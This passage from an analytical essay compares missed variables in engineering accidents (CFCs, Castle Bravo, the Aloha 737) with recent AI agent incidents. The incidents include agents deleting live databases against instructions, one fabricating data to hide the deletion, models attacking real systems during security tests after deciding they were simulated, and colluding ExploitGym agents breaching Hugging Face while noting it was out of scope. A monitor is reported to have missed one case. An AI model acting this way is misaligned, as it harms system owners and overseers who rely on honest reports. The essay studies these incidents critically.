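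Paying closer attention would have helped here too, though less than with CFCs in general. Researchers knew about the polar clouds, which satellites had observed by 1982. A NASA satellite had also recorded the low ozone values, but the processing software marked unusually low readings as suspect, and scientists were still checking them when the British team published. Researchers lacked a measurement of how fast the reaction ran on ice. A better reasoner might have asked for that measurement, but could hardly have deduced the result.

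The damage built up over years, and governments agreed to restrict CFCs in 1987. In his 1995 Nobel lecture, the chemist Paul Crutzen argued that it could easily have been worse. Bromine destroys ozone far more effectively than the chlorine in CFCs does. If industry had developed bromine compounds instead, there could have been an ozone hole everywhere and in every season during the 1970s, before atmospheric chemists knew enough to understand it.

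### Whether a bomb could ignite the atmosphere

Nuclear physicists also considered a much worse possibility and correctly ruled it out. In the summer of 1942, while planning the first atomic bomb, Edward Teller asked whether a nuclear explosion could ignite the atmosphere. Air is mostly nitrogen, and nitrogen nuclei can release energy if they collide hard enough to fuse. If that energy heated the surrounding air enough to fuse too, the reaction would spread around the world. Hans Bethe's calculations during the war indicated that this would not happen.

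In 1946 Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller set out the argument in a Los Alamos report, *Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs*. They compared the energy that fusion would add to a patch of hot air with the energy the patch would lose as radiation. They had no good measurements of how often nitrogen nuclei fuse, so they assumed a high rate. Even so, the losses exceeded the gains at every temperature. In an explosion large enough to trap some of the radiation, collisions between electrons and light would drain more energy.

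This analysis also leaves out a great deal about real explosions, but it is more robust than the prediction of Bravo's yield. Bravo's designers had to account for every reaction that contributed much energy, and they missed one. The physicists only had to show that the air would lose energy faster than fusion could supply it, which would still have been true if they had overlooked a small reaction. The losses followed from well-tested physics, since electrons radiate strongly when they pass nuclei with as much charge as nitrogen's.

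Bravo's yield also stayed below its upper limit, although it exceeded the best estimate. An agent can therefore sometimes guard against variables it has never thought of by calculating a limit on how bad the outcome could be, provided the limit doesn't depend on those variables. The physicists of 1946 were not quite sure that their limit met this condition. They asked for further work because their argument was complex and lacked a satisfactory experimental basis.

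### Epistemic accidents and normal accidents

Downer uses the Aloha case to define an *epistemic accident*, one caused by a technological belief that turns out to be false even though people had good reasons to hold it. He contrasts it with sociologist Charles Perrow's *normal accident*, in which small, familiar faults combine in a way nobody expected.

Perrow's main example is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. In Downer's summary, moisture from a blocked filter tripped some valves, and the backup valves happened to be closed. A tag hanging from a switch hid the light that would have shown they were closed. A relief valve then malfunctioned while its indicator showed no problem. Engineers already knew that filters block and valves stick, but the disaster came from these faults occurring together, and a large plant has too many possible combinations of faults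 for anyone to check. If a billion independent combinations could each cause a disaster, and each had a one-in-a-billion chance of occurring in a given year, the chance of at least one occurring that year would be 63 percent.

According to Downer, normal accidents are most likely in systems with many interacting parts and little time to intervene, while epistemic accidents are most likely in new kinds of system, where people have the least experience. Downer adds that the exact combination of failures in a normal accident will probably never recur, and that engineers learn little from it about valves, whereas epistemic accidents recur until someone corrects the belief behind them. If Flight 243 had vanished into the Pacific, Downer argues, other old 737s would have failed in the same way. The de Havilland Comet, an early jet airliner, had already failed repeatedly like this. One broke up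 over the Mediterranean in January 1954, and investigators couldn't work out why. Another broke up three months later, probably from the same cause, metal fatigue.

In a normal accident, the agent's model may contain every relevant part, but the agent lacks the computing power to work through the combinations. More computing power helps, although the number of combinations can grow faster than any computer's capacity. In an epistemic accident, the agent's model is false, so the agent could compute perfectly and still be wrong.

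Downer's argument that epistemic accidents must exist doesn't depend on Aloha. No test reproduces the world exactly, so engineers have to judge which differences can be ignored, and some of those judgments will be reasonable but wrong. That is hard to deny, but Downer also claims that the wrong judgments may be indistinguishable from the right ones until something fails. This seems too strong, at least for Aloha. Boeing's test fuselage was new, dry and well bonded, and anyone could have listed the ways in which an old aircraft in Hawaii differed from it. The list would have shown where the evidence was weak, though not which difference was dangerous.

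The link with novelty matters more for the wider dispute, because the critics think powerful agents will create new situations. Bravo used a new fuel, and CFCs were a new substance. Aluminium aircraft were familiar by the time of the Aloha accident, but airliners that had made so many flights were new. Maclin describes how the industry turned its attention to fatigue cracks in the 1980s, when many aircraft were nearing or passing the end of their planned service life.

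### Why airliners rarely fail

If well-founded false beliefs are unavoidable, we need to explain why air travel is so safe. Downer estimates from accident rates, in *What Boeing's Door-Plug Debacle Says About the Future of Aviation Safety*, that the critical systems of modern airliners average more than a billion hours between failures. An optimist can fairly cite this as a case where people built an extremely complicated machine and found nearly all the variables that matter to keeping it in the air.

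Downer agrees that the record is astonishing but doesn't think analysis alone produced it. To make a system that fails once in 10,000 hours, engineers have to understand whatever might happen to it in 10,000 hours. Each further tenfold improvement requires them to understand rarer and stranger conditions. A thousand aircraft flying day and night would need more than a century to accumulate a billion hours, so no test programme could cover that many. In his account, manufacturers calculated and tested whatever they could, then removed the remaining errors by studying decades of crashes and near misses. This worked because designs changed slowly. Lessons from one aircraft applied to the next only if the two were much alike, so manufacturers put off attractive innovations. They were slow to adopt composite materials, for example, because they would have had to give up decades of experience with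 aluminium.

Events after the Aloha accident fit this explanation. Engineers revised their understanding of fatigue, and the FAA began to require evidence from full-scale tests that widespread cracking would not occur within an aircraft's planned life. Aircraft still developed cracks, but once people knew what to look for, they could find them on the ground. The Flight Safety Foundation counts about a dozen later cases that the FAA has discussed and about 100 FAA directives on the problem. In one of these cases, in 1998, maintenance workers found a hidden 20-inch crack in a Boeing 727.

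The explanation is plausible but hard to test, because engineers' calculations, materials and training improved over the same decades, and there is no history of aviation without crashes to compare against. It also can't explain every discovery of a missing variable. Molina and Rowland discovered the danger of CFCs before anyone had observed the harm, and the physicists who studied atmospheric ignition couldn't have learned from a failure. Foresight worked in those cases because a few well-understood physical processes determined most of the answer, which is less true of a riveted joint after 19 years in salt air.

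If Downer is right, his explanation should reassure the optimist a good deal about familiar technologies. A superhuman agent could start with the lessons of every recorded crash and forget none of them. It would have much less evidence to draw on if it designed something unlike anything that had flown before. It could reduce the risk of overlooking a variable by keeping to proven designs, as manufacturers do, but it would give up some of the advantage of being superhuman.

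Greater ability should also change the mix of accidents. Downer wrote his essay after a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 in January 2024, apparently because someone had left out some bolts. He found this strange because when a manufacturer is responsible for an airliner's failure, the cause is nearly always something that experts' tests and models were too limited to reveal. Rules and checks remove ordinary mistakes first. Suppose, for illustration, that 90 of every 100 accidents in some industry come from avoidable mistakes and 10 from well-founded false beliefs. A better reasoner prevents 99 percent of the mistakes and half of the rest. About 6 accidents remain, so the industry is much safer, as the optimist expects, but false beliefs now cause roughly 85 percent of them, as the critic fears.

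### What case histories leave out

Writers choose cases like these because something went wrong, and nobody has counted the omissions that did no harm. We therefore can't tell from these cases whether omissions lead to disaster at an alarming rate, such as one in ten, or very rarely, such as one in ten million.

Kunkle and Ristvet's history includes some harmless omissions. Before the Mike test in 1952, scientists considered whether the explosion could set off an underwater landslide and a tsunami, or its dust could cool the Earth. They judged the chance of a landslide too small to justify major changes, though they still planned precautions, and found no appreciable risk to the climate. A naval weather officer later argued that such explosions might cause typhoons, but others rejected this after comparing his claims with photographs and weather records. These judgments held up, and few people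 have heard of them. But even a correct judgment can fail to apply under different conditions. In 1962 an 8.3-megaton bomb exploded over open ocean near Johnston Island, close enough to the surface to raise a wave that caused damage in Hawaii.

The possibility that a nuclear explosion would ignite the atmosphere is the most extreme example of the selection problem. If the physicists who ruled it out had been wrong, nobody would have survived to record the mistake. Any historian who looks back will therefore find that they were right, so human survival is not evidence that physicists are good at ruling out such dangers. Their argument deserves trust because other physicists can check it.

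Hindsight makes missing variables look easier to find than they were. Someone who knows which joint failed can pick out the reports about that joint from thousands of others. FAA staff had to decide which joints to inspect across a large fleet. One of them later testified that they based the decision on which joint was statistically most likely to crack and on the amount of work involved. Acting on every warning this strong might have grounded much of the fleet. To test whether a better reasoner would have seen the danger, an investigator would need to give it all the reports, including the ones that came to nothing, without telling it what happened.

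Popular accounts can also settle on the wrong cause. In March 1954 Lewis Strauss, who chaired the US Atomic Energy Commission, told the press that the wind had shifted and carried Bravo's fallout to the islands. The scientists who ran the test disagreed, because the important high-altitude winds had differed from the forecast by only about 10 degrees. But the wind became a standard part of the story, alongside the unexpected yield. Someone who relied on that version to prevent another accident would improve the weather forecast and the nuclear data, but could still fail to evacuate people from nearby islands before a test.

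### What a better reasoner would have found

A superhuman agent with access to all the records would very probably have grounded the Aloha aircraft, because it would have connected the corrosion reports, the crack on the sister aircraft, the short flights and the poor state of the fleet. But the airline, the manufacturer and the regulator each held part of this information and did not share everything, and greater intelligence alone would not have given the agent access to it all.

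Discovering that chlorine from CFCs destroys ozone depended on asking what eventually happens to CFCs in the atmosphere. An agent that routinely traced where each new substance finally breaks down would have had a fair chance of discovering this well before 1974, and it could check far more substances than any team of chemists has time for. Missing such a reaction is the kind of oversight that optimists have most reason to expect capable agents to avoid.

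Reasoning alone would not have shown how lithium-7 behaves when fast neutrons hit it, how fast the chlorine reaction runs on ice, or how strong a joint is when it has tiny cracks at every rivet. But laboratories of the time could have measured all three, and an agent that reasoned well and listed its untested assumptions might have ordered the tests. Whether it picked the right ones would depend largely on how long the list was, because it would have to choose using the same model that contained the error. It would probably choose better than people, but these cases don't show how much better.

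Bravo's fallout is the hardest case for the optimist, because people could learn how debris from such a large explosion on a reef would fall only by setting one off. A smaller explosion might have given a hint, but someone would have had to decide how to scale up the result. Even a superhuman agent could not have made a reliable forecast from the existing data. It could still have recognised that the forecast was unreliable and moved the people of Rongelap onto a ship, as the authorities had done with the people of Ujelang sixteen months earlier.

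## What incidents with AI agents show

AI agents have begun to cause accidents. Most of these agents are language models that repeatedly write out reasoning, take an action on a computer and read the result. Investigators can often read what an agent wrote just before it did the damage, which they can't do with a pilot or an engineer. In a few cases they have also rerun the agent with different evidence to see whether it would act differently. We can therefore ask whether the decisive variable was unrepresented, unused or unvalued, although some cases don't fit neatly into any of these categories.

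### Deleted databases

In April 2026 a coding agent running on Anthropic's AI model Claude Opus 4.6 deleted the live database of PocketOS, a platform for rental businesses. Gizmochina, citing PocketOS's founder Jer Crane, reports that the agent was doing routine work in a test environment when its login credentials failed to match. Instead of asking for help, it found another credential elsewhere in the company's files and used it to delete a storage volume, which held live data. The deletion took nine seconds, destroyed the backups and caused a 30-hour outage, according to OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026). Chandler's *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company's Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails* (2026) reports that the agent had instructions not to run destructive commands unless someone explicitly asked for them.

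Whether the volume held live data was decisive, but the agent seems not to have taken it into account. Coding agents can distinguish test data from live data, and this one could have checked or asked. But the evidence is thin, because the public account comes from Crane and from what the agent wrote when he questioned it afterwards. A language model asked to explain a mistake can write a plausible confession from the record in front of it, even if that confession doesn't describe the real cause.

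A case from July 2025 is harder to classify. Jason Lemkin, a technology entrepreneur, was trying out Replit's coding agent and had declared a freeze on all changes. The agent deleted a live database anyway, wiping out data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies, according to Fortune (2025). The freeze was in the agent's instructions, so it had the relevant information but may have failed to check it. OECD's *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025), an AI-generated summary, adds that the agent then fabricated data to cover up the error. Carelessness could explain the deletion, but it hardly explains the fabrication, which suggests that the agent gave little weight to telling Lemkin the truth.

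Pinker expects intelligence to remove elementary blunders like these, and there is some evidence that better models make fewer of them. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a web page based on Anthropic's safety report for Claude Mythos Preview, gives failure rates on a test of destructive actions in live systems. The rate was 25 percent for Claude Opus 4.5, 8.2 percent for Opus 4.6 and 0.8 percent for Mythos Preview. That is a large improvement, but an agent with an independent 0.8 percent chance of failing in each of a hundred such situations would still have about a 55 percent chance of failing at least once.

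### Real systems taken for simulated ones

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a stranger mistake by more capable agents. During security tests that were supposed to be entirely fictional, Claude models broke into the systems of three real organisations. Each model had to break into a machine on an invented network and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Its prompt described the environment as a simulation without internet access. But because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the outside company that built the tests, the machines could reach the internet without either company knowing.

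In that first account, published on 30 July, Anthropic mainly blamed the set-up. It said the models had mistaken real systems for part of the exercise because they relied on the information in the prompt. If so, the incidents were clear examples of errors of abstraction, since the models had grouped real and simulated targets together.

In September, Anthropic published a longer assessment that withdrew much of this. Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident, from January, and said its claims about what Claude believed had been too strong, because they were based on what Claude said it believed. Its researchers had meanwhile restarted the models from points in the original records, sometimes after editing the evidence, to see whether they would act differently.

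| Model | What it wrote about its target | What happened in the reruns |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | The company was real, but part of the exercise | It attacked much less often when clues showed that nobody had authorised the attack |
| Internal research model | The internet was a full replica, until it realised otherwise and stopped | It carried on attacking in most reruns |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Everything was a simulation | It carried on when the evidence of a real target became clearer, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous |

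Anthropic first estimated that Opus 4.7 did the most serious damage. The fictional target shared its name with a real company, and in four runs the model broke into that company's systems and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. It recognised that the company was real but didn't consider whether it had permission. The reruns suggest that the model could have used permission as a variable, because it took permission into account once the evidence pointed to it.

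The research model made the clearest mistake about its situation. It spent a long time testing whether the internet was real and decided that it had access to a full copy. Later it noticed that a machine it had broken into belonged to a cloud account unconnected to the exercise, concluded that the target was real, and stopped. In July, Anthropic cited this as a hopeful sign about newer models. But the model usually carried on in the reruns, so the good outcome may have been luck, and one run is poor evidence of how an agent generally behaves.

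The case that worries Anthropic most involves Mythos 5, which uploaded a malicious software package to PyPI, the public repository for most Python software. In the hour or so before PyPI removed the package, 15 real systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to get into a security company's database. Early in the run, the model had written that publishing the package would be wrong on the real internet. It later concluded that the internet it was using was staged, partly because the date on the machines was 2026.

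The theorems on merging states help explain what happened next. Mythos 5 repeatedly responded to signs of a real target by noting that its next step would work whether the environment was real or simulated. An agent that cares only about retrieving the hidden text has good reason to ignore the difference, because both states call for the same action and the action is worth the same in each. The states do differ for the people who own the systems. But by the standard of the task, whether the target was real mattered very little, so ignoring it was not an oversight.

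Mythos 5 gave some weight to avoiding attacks on real systems, since unambiguous evidence that a system was real made it stop. Suppose an agent assigns a value of 1 to finishing the task and −H to attacking a real system. It should go ahead only while it puts the chance that the system is real below 1/H. If H is 20, it stops at 5 percent. An agent that carries on until it is practically certain the system is real has an H barely above 1. Mythos 5 gave no probabilities, so nobody can work out its H, but clearer evidence made it more likely to acknowledge possible harm without much changing what it did, which is how an agent with a low H would behave.

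There is also evidence that its belief was skewed. Anthropic showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the same computer outputs one at a time, without the rest of the run, and the copies were much more likely to recognise a real system. So the model could interpret the evidence correctly, but interpreted it differently while it had a task to finish. Anthropic calls this biased reasoning. It doesn't fit any of the three ways to miss a variable, because the agent had the variable, consulted it, and reached the answer that let it continue.

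This false belief should trouble optimists more than the deleted databases do. Their argument that capable agents find better abstractions assumes that bad ones get in the agent's way, but this belief removed a reason to stop. Anthropic looked for a cause, such as training that rewarded such beliefs, but found no definite one. Biased reasoning did occur in training runs, but it didn't become more common as training went on, and adding more training aimed at good conduct reduced it.

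Correcting the false premise wouldn't have been enough in every case either. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. The testers had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access, and it still took unauthorised actions on the live internet.

### Agents that knew and went ahead

The largest incident so far involved agents that mostly understood whose systems they were attacking. In July 2026 OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a set of tasks in which an agent must break into a program using one specified flaw. ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30 to 40 percent of the programs can't be broken into that way. Agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat. About 1,200 of them, which were supposed to work in isolation, found a way to exchange messages, and about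 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They gained access to private code and database records.

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that agents often wrote that the attack was outside their task. It found none that had concluded the attack was an intended part of the task. One agent wrote that the user had authorised only the target server. Another admitted that the attack was out of scope but continued, giving the reason "task impossible, peers doing it." These findings are evidence against Fortune's (2026) suggestion in late July that the agents may not even have considered the attack cheating. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research.

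Hugging Face's interests are therefore the best example here of a variable that agents tracked but gave almost no weight. One agent did refuse to take part, and another avoided shutting down Hugging Face's machines because of the ethical risk. When one agent proposed emailing the owner of a private dataset, another objected that this would be social engineering, and the first dropped the idea. But a search of about 1,300 transcripts found only three to six in which an agent considered alerting a person, and no agent alerted anyone.

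The agents also made an error by the standard of their own goal. Within hours they had found an unintended way to produce the correct answers, which would have earned full marks. They didn't use it, because they had read the paper that describes ExploitGym and inferred that a grader would check how they had reached each answer. OpenAI ran no such check. Much of what the agents did next was search for information about this imaginary grader, and that search led to the attack on Hugging Face. Wijk and colleagues had an AI system classify the motives of 100 agents that joined at the busiest time, and it found that 97 were interested in the grader.

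The belief about the grader was reasonable but false, much like the beliefs behind Downer's epistemic accidents. Hundreds of agents pooled their findings for days. They held other theories too, for instance about why their machines kept restarting, and gave some of them up when other agents reported counterexamples. As critics would expect, they kept the belief about the grader because it produced no visible failures. They could test it only by submitting an answer, which ended the run.

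This combination matters for the dispute because it shows the difference between the optimist's two readings of "everything that matters". The agents' mistake about their own goal gave them a reason to attack, and little restrained them because they lacked concern for Hugging Face. They would have had much less reason to go near Hugging Face if they had been right about the grader, and even with that mistake, they would only have wasted time if they had cared more about its owners.

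People had missed things too. OpenAI's technical report describes how agents used an internal software store to communicate as early as May and caused an outage there in early July. OpenAI investigated, replaced the store with a fresh copy and restarted its experiments on 7 July. Less than a day after the first agents in the restarted experiments began running, some were exchanging messages again. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several signs or failed to act on them. As with the cracked joints on the Boeing 737, the organisation had relevant information on file and didn't make enough use of it.

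### How much the records can establish

None of these cases depended on a variable that was clearly missing from the agent's model. This is weak evidence that agents track everything that matters, because the cases could hardly have revealed such a gap. Language models learn from an enormous amount of human writing, so they have some representation of nearly everything an investigator could name. A danger that nobody has a word for might take years to do visible harm, and investigators would then have to discover it.

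The rates are also hard to interpret. Anthropic first reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six that led to break-ins, or about one in 23,500. But the model had little occasion to attack anyone in runs where the internet was closed or the intended solution was easy to find. At Hugging Face, by contrast, more than 90 percent of the 533 agents that had already been exchanging messages for some hours joined the attack. For the deleted databases, there is no count of the sessions in which an agent checked first and nothing happened.

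METR has documented dozens of other incidents across the major AI companies, according to The Decoder, and wants companies to log them systematically. For now, outsiders see mostly what companies choose to show. Anthropic analysed its own four incidents. METR has agreed to investigate them with wide access to staff and records. The November report covered in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* is a separate project. Other outside checks have been narrower. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) is based only on the company's own report, and Anthropic could have vetoed the review but removed nothing from it.

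The inquiry at OpenAI went deeper but also had weaknesses. Wijk and colleagues spent six days there and could read only a fraction of the material, so they delegated most of the reading to copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, the model that had powered about 5 percent of the agents in the attack. It often adopted the point of view of the agent whose record it was reading, and the investigators couldn't rule out that it had misled them. OpenAI also set the dates they could examine and had the right to remove confidential details.

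All of the classifications rely on what the agents wrote, and the Mythos 5 case shows how misleading that can be. Anthropic's reruns are better evidence because they show what an agent does when a fact changes. No comparable experiment exists for PocketOS or Replit.

### Better models or wider reach

Anthropic thinks its incidents would not have occurred if the test machines had been cut off from the internet as intended. In July it also thought that a prompt stating which systems were off limits would probably have kept the models away from the internet. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* also mostly blames poorly controlled testing. Newer models seem better too. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, compared with roughly 30 percent for the later Opus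 5 and Mythos 5.1. An optimist can expect such errors to become rare if this trend continues.

I think the evidence for the trend is weaker than it looks. The newer models acted harmfully only after stating that their environment was simulated, and in this test they were right, so the test can't show how often they would be wrong about a real system. Progress on one kind of error also didn't carry over to another. Mythos Preview did very well on the test of destructive actions, but the later Mythos 5 was the worst of the models Anthropic tested at staying within the bounds of a task. Opus 4.7, an older and less capable model, had recognised that its target was real, whereas Mythos 5 insisted that its own surroundings were not.

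Critics can argue that greater ability made the mistakes more harmful. To publish its package, Mythos 5 needed an account, which required an email address that it got only after a series of failed attempts. A weaker model with the same false belief would probably have given up there, and nobody outside the test would have noticed. Mythos 5 went on to enter the database of a security company that had nothing to do with the exercise and that the model didn't know existed when it published the package. Similarly, the agents at OpenAI reached goals together that Wijk and colleagues doubt any one of them could have reached alone.

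These agents were very good at breaking into computers but much less good at working out where they were, so they were not superhuman across the board. Their judgment may catch up, but until it does, safeguards have to work without it. Anthropic's results on those safeguards were mixed. The filters it ships with a recent public model would have blocked its three main incidents. But a newer type of monitor, which checks a model's reasoning for signs of sabotage or recklessness, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because it also accepted the model's argument that everything was simulated.
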